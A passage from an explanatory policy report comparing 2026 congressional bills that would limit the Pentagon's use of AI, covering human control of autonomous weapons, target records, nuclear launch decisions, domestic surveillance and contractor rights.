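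Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. MeriTalk reports that the bill's restrictions would also cover intelligence and other support that the Pentagon gives to other federal agencies.

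Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her bill to become part of the main text of the 2027 defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead largely followed a proposal by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Republican majority accepted on June 10. According to Liang, the committee's text would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the systems record how they select targets. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The committee's text has the best chance of passing, but it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills and so would do the least to support the promise about surveillance.

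The case for a statute is strongest on autonomous weapons, where Pentagon policy already contains a rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that the department can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Trump ordered a rewrite in the same month as the letter. But the House committee's version of the defence act would require the Pentagon to update the directive itself and would leave it more discretion.

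The defence bill has moved slowly. A Senate vote to take it up failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, because ending debate needs 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026) were still comparing a version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. On October 22, the Center for American Progress asked lawmakers to put strong limits in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

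The Pentagon's main objection is that the limits are unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, according to a report carried by Newswav. If he is right, a law against it would barely restrict the Pentagon. But he did not define mass surveillance, and building profiles of Americans from purchased data is probably legal now.

Others doubt that the bills would work as written. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that none of the proposals fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time an operator needs to check hundreds of suggested targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that the Senate text would also cover the software planners now use to suggest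 what to attack and with which weapons. He said this raises thorny questions. Rules designed for a missile's guidance system may not suit planning software.

The defence bills could also weaken suppliers' contracts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to provisions in both chambers' bills that would presume the government has broad rights to use whatever a contractor delivers, unless the contractor proves otherwise. The letter discusses these rights for technical data, and it is unclear whether the presumption would cover a model's weights. If it did, a lab would have to prove its right to restrict a model it had already delivered.

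Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills bind only the Pentagon, so the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security could still profile the city's residents. Slotkin's bill gives residents no new right to sue. The Senate committee would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Last year's defence act has a similar weakness, because it created an AI steering committee with no dedicated staff or budget, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

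Schiff's bill would protect personnel who report misuse of AI, including through anonymous channels. The other bills' limits on surveillance may depend on this kind of protection, because an agency would build its profiles of the city's residents on a classified network, where neither the residents nor the lab could see them. A court would probably learn of the profiles only if someone who worked on the project reported them.
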